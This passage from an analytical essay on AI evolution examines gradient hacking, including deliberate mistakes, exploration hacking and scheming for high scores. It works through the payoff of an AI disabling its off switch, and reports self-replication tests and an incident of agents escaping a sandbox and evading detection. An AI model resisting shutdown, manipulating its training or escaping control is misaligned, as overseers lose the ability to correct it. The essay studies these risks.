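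This describes a single deployed model well, but a series of releases less accurately. Boudry himself observes that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which affects what later models inherit. That feedback works against the deception that companies notice. If unnoticed deception makes a model more popular, though, the feedback could favor it.

The last dispute is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that caution can cause harm too. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. But he is open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and supports a ban on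 releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides largely agree about the most dangerous kind of system, but disagree about how soon it could appear and how much else to regulate.

### Self-play and arms races

Hendrycks also worries that evolving AI systems could become trapped in arms races, like predators and prey. Arms races need competition but not reproduction, so they can arise during training.

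Self-play is the clearest example. The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so it always faced a player of about its own strength. According to Hendrycks, it began beating typical human players after two hours.

In a simple model, an attacker has strength a, a defender has strength d, and the attacker's chance of winning depends only on a − d. Each player's gradient raises its own strength. If both gain 0.01 per step, both are stronger by 10 after a thousand steps, but the attacker still wins half its games. Biologists see the same pattern when predators and prey both become faster but the predators catch prey as often as before.

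Neither player leaves offspring in self-play. In AlphaZero, one network plays both sides, and training uses the games to update that network's parameters. It doesn't copy the winner or delete the loser. Self-play can reward bluffing in poker, or attacking a rival's pieces and protecting the king in chess, because these help win the game, but it doesn't reward a network for leaving more copies of itself or protecting its own parameters.

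Developers can add reproduction by replacing losing networks with copies of winning ones, as in population-based training. Selection then favours whatever makes a network more likely to win. Selection can also occur without competition, as with Lewontin's bacteria, which have no need to compete for their broth. Evidence that training produces competitive behaviour is therefore not evidence that it selects for leaving copies.

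### Cheating genes and gradient hacking

Natural selection can also favour a part of an organism at the expense of the whole. Animals usually carry two copies of each gene, and meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of reaching the offspring. Some genes raise their own chance above one half. In fruit flies, for example, a group of genes called Segregation Distorter disables sperm that carry the other version.

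Suppose a cheating gene gets into 90% of a carrier's offspring instead of 50%, but carriers have 20% fewer offspring. While the gene is rare, nearly every carrier has just one copy of it, so the number of copies grows each generation by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.44

The gene spreads even though it harms the animals that carry it.

AI safety researchers use the term "gradient hacking" for the possibility that a neural network influences how training changes it, perhaps to protect a goal that the trainers would want to remove. Unlike a gene that cheats in meiosis, a subnetwork that resists its gradient doesn't gain copies, and at best stays as it is. SGD has no step in which one part of the network could take another part's place in the next generation, so it doesn't select for subnetworks that are better and better at resisting.

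Even keeping its original goal is difficult for a network. Suppose x measures the network's goal, where 0 is the original goal and 1 is the goal that training favours. The loss is (1 − x)²/2, so training would normally move x to 1. Suppose the network also makes deliberate mistakes whenever its goal differs from the original, which adds kx²/2 to the loss. With k = 9, the total loss is lowest at x = 0.1, so the original goal seems almost fully protected.

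But k is also a parameter, so SGD changes it too. The slope for k is x²/2, which is 0.005 at this point, so training gradually weakens the tendency to make deliberate mistakes. As k falls, x rises, which makes k fall faster. The protection disappears after about 670 units of time, and x reaches 1. Without any protection, x would have covered 99% of the distance in 4.6 units. To stop this, the network would also have to protect k, and whatever protects k.

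Gradient hacking therefore needs a different mechanism from the one that spreads cheating genes. Three might work, and none of them requires the network to leave copies of itself. The deliberate mistakes might depend on parameters that the network needs for other tasks, so that SGD can't remove them without making the network worse at those tasks. In reinforcement learning, a network also produces the answers it learns from, so it could avoid trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. Or a scheming AI could get high scores on purpose, so that training changes it little. The last two strategies require a network that either understands its own training and plans around it or has habits that happen to have the same effect.

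### Self-preservation without evolution

Zador and LeCun reassured readers that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Even if they are right, an AI might still protect itself because doing so helps it achieve another goal. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarizes this argument, called instrumental convergence, as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich treat the argument as outside the scope of their paper, but they quote another AI researcher, Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that AI systems would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people built them otherwise.

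Suppose an AI achieves one unit of its goal each day and could run for 100 days, but its owner plans to switch it off after 10. It achieves 10 units if it cooperates, but 99 if it spends the first day disabling the off switch. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to prove theorems or sell shoes, and it doesn't depend on the AI's ancestry.

The argument still requires the AI to care about results far enough ahead, know that someone may switch it off, and have some way to prevent this. If the task takes only five days, the AI gains nothing by running for longer. If a failed attempt to disable the switch leads to immediate shutdown, the attempt is worth making only if it has more than about a 10% chance of working. An AI with a reason to survive might therefore cooperate for as long as its owner watches it closely.

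Boudry finds instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He thinks a desire for self-preservation must come either directly from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In his view, the argument confuses two meanings of "goal", the lasting drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, temporary targets of software. A language model that nobody is using does nothing. He also cites Drexler's observation that a modern AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a short task and then stop, with no lasting entity that could want to survive.

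These are good reasons to doubt that every intelligent system will protect itself, but they don't rule out the kind of system the argument describes, which could get its long-term goal from its training or its instructions. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that AI has already moved from chatbots to agents that pursue a goal for an hour or so, and expected agents with lasting goals soon.

The evidence from current models is hard to interpret. After Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless examples of cheating, it tried to avoid shutdown in tests, although neither programmers nor generations of blind selection had given it a survival drive. Boudry would probably say that it was imitating characters from its training text, as he says of deception and blackmail. He cites the Google researcher Séb Krier, who argues that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue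 AI would write. Imitation may well be the cause, but the behaviour could still be harmful if the model can act on what it writes.

### Evidence on autonomous copying

Everyone in the debate treats AI systems that reproduce without supervision as dangerous, so it matters how close current systems are to doing this. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint reporting that AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and a 2026 preprint reporting that language models broke into other computers through security flaws and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues add that this ability did not evolve but could allow a transition to an ecosystem.

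RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides self-replication into smaller parts. It tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, steal a model's parameters, install the model on new machines and keep it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, succeeded more than half the time when allowed ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

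Developers have released much more capable models since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. But the tests measured separate steps under simplified conditions, and a real attempt would need all the steps to work in sequence. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps would complete the whole series only about 11% of the time. The researchers also asked the models to do these things, so the tests measured ability and not inclination.

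A system that copies itself once is also far from evolving. A lineage can grow only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone shuts it down. If the average is 0.9, a thousand copies dwindle to about one after 66 generations. And if all the copies are identical, selection can't favor one over another. Boudry and Friederich place most computer viruses among the marginal cases of natural selection because the viruses reproduce but don't mutate.

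Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn these conditions into a checklist. They propose that regulators ask whether "this system become[s] a lineage", which depends on five properties:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or parameters persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways of varying these, such as rewriting its own code;
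- whether rewards, market success or evading control favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud computers.

They also want developers to keep records of how each version descends from earlier ones, and to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision.

Another commenter on Boudry's essay saw replication in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter said the agents stole credentials and moved their control software between public services over a weekend without human help. They also set up many short-lived sandboxes (isolated places to run programs) to avoid detection.

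If this account is right, agents can break into outside systems and set up new places to run without human help, which covers parts of Rana and Singh's list. But even a large number of sandboxes would be a lineage only if some agents started more new agents than others did, and the new agents inherited whatever caused the difference.
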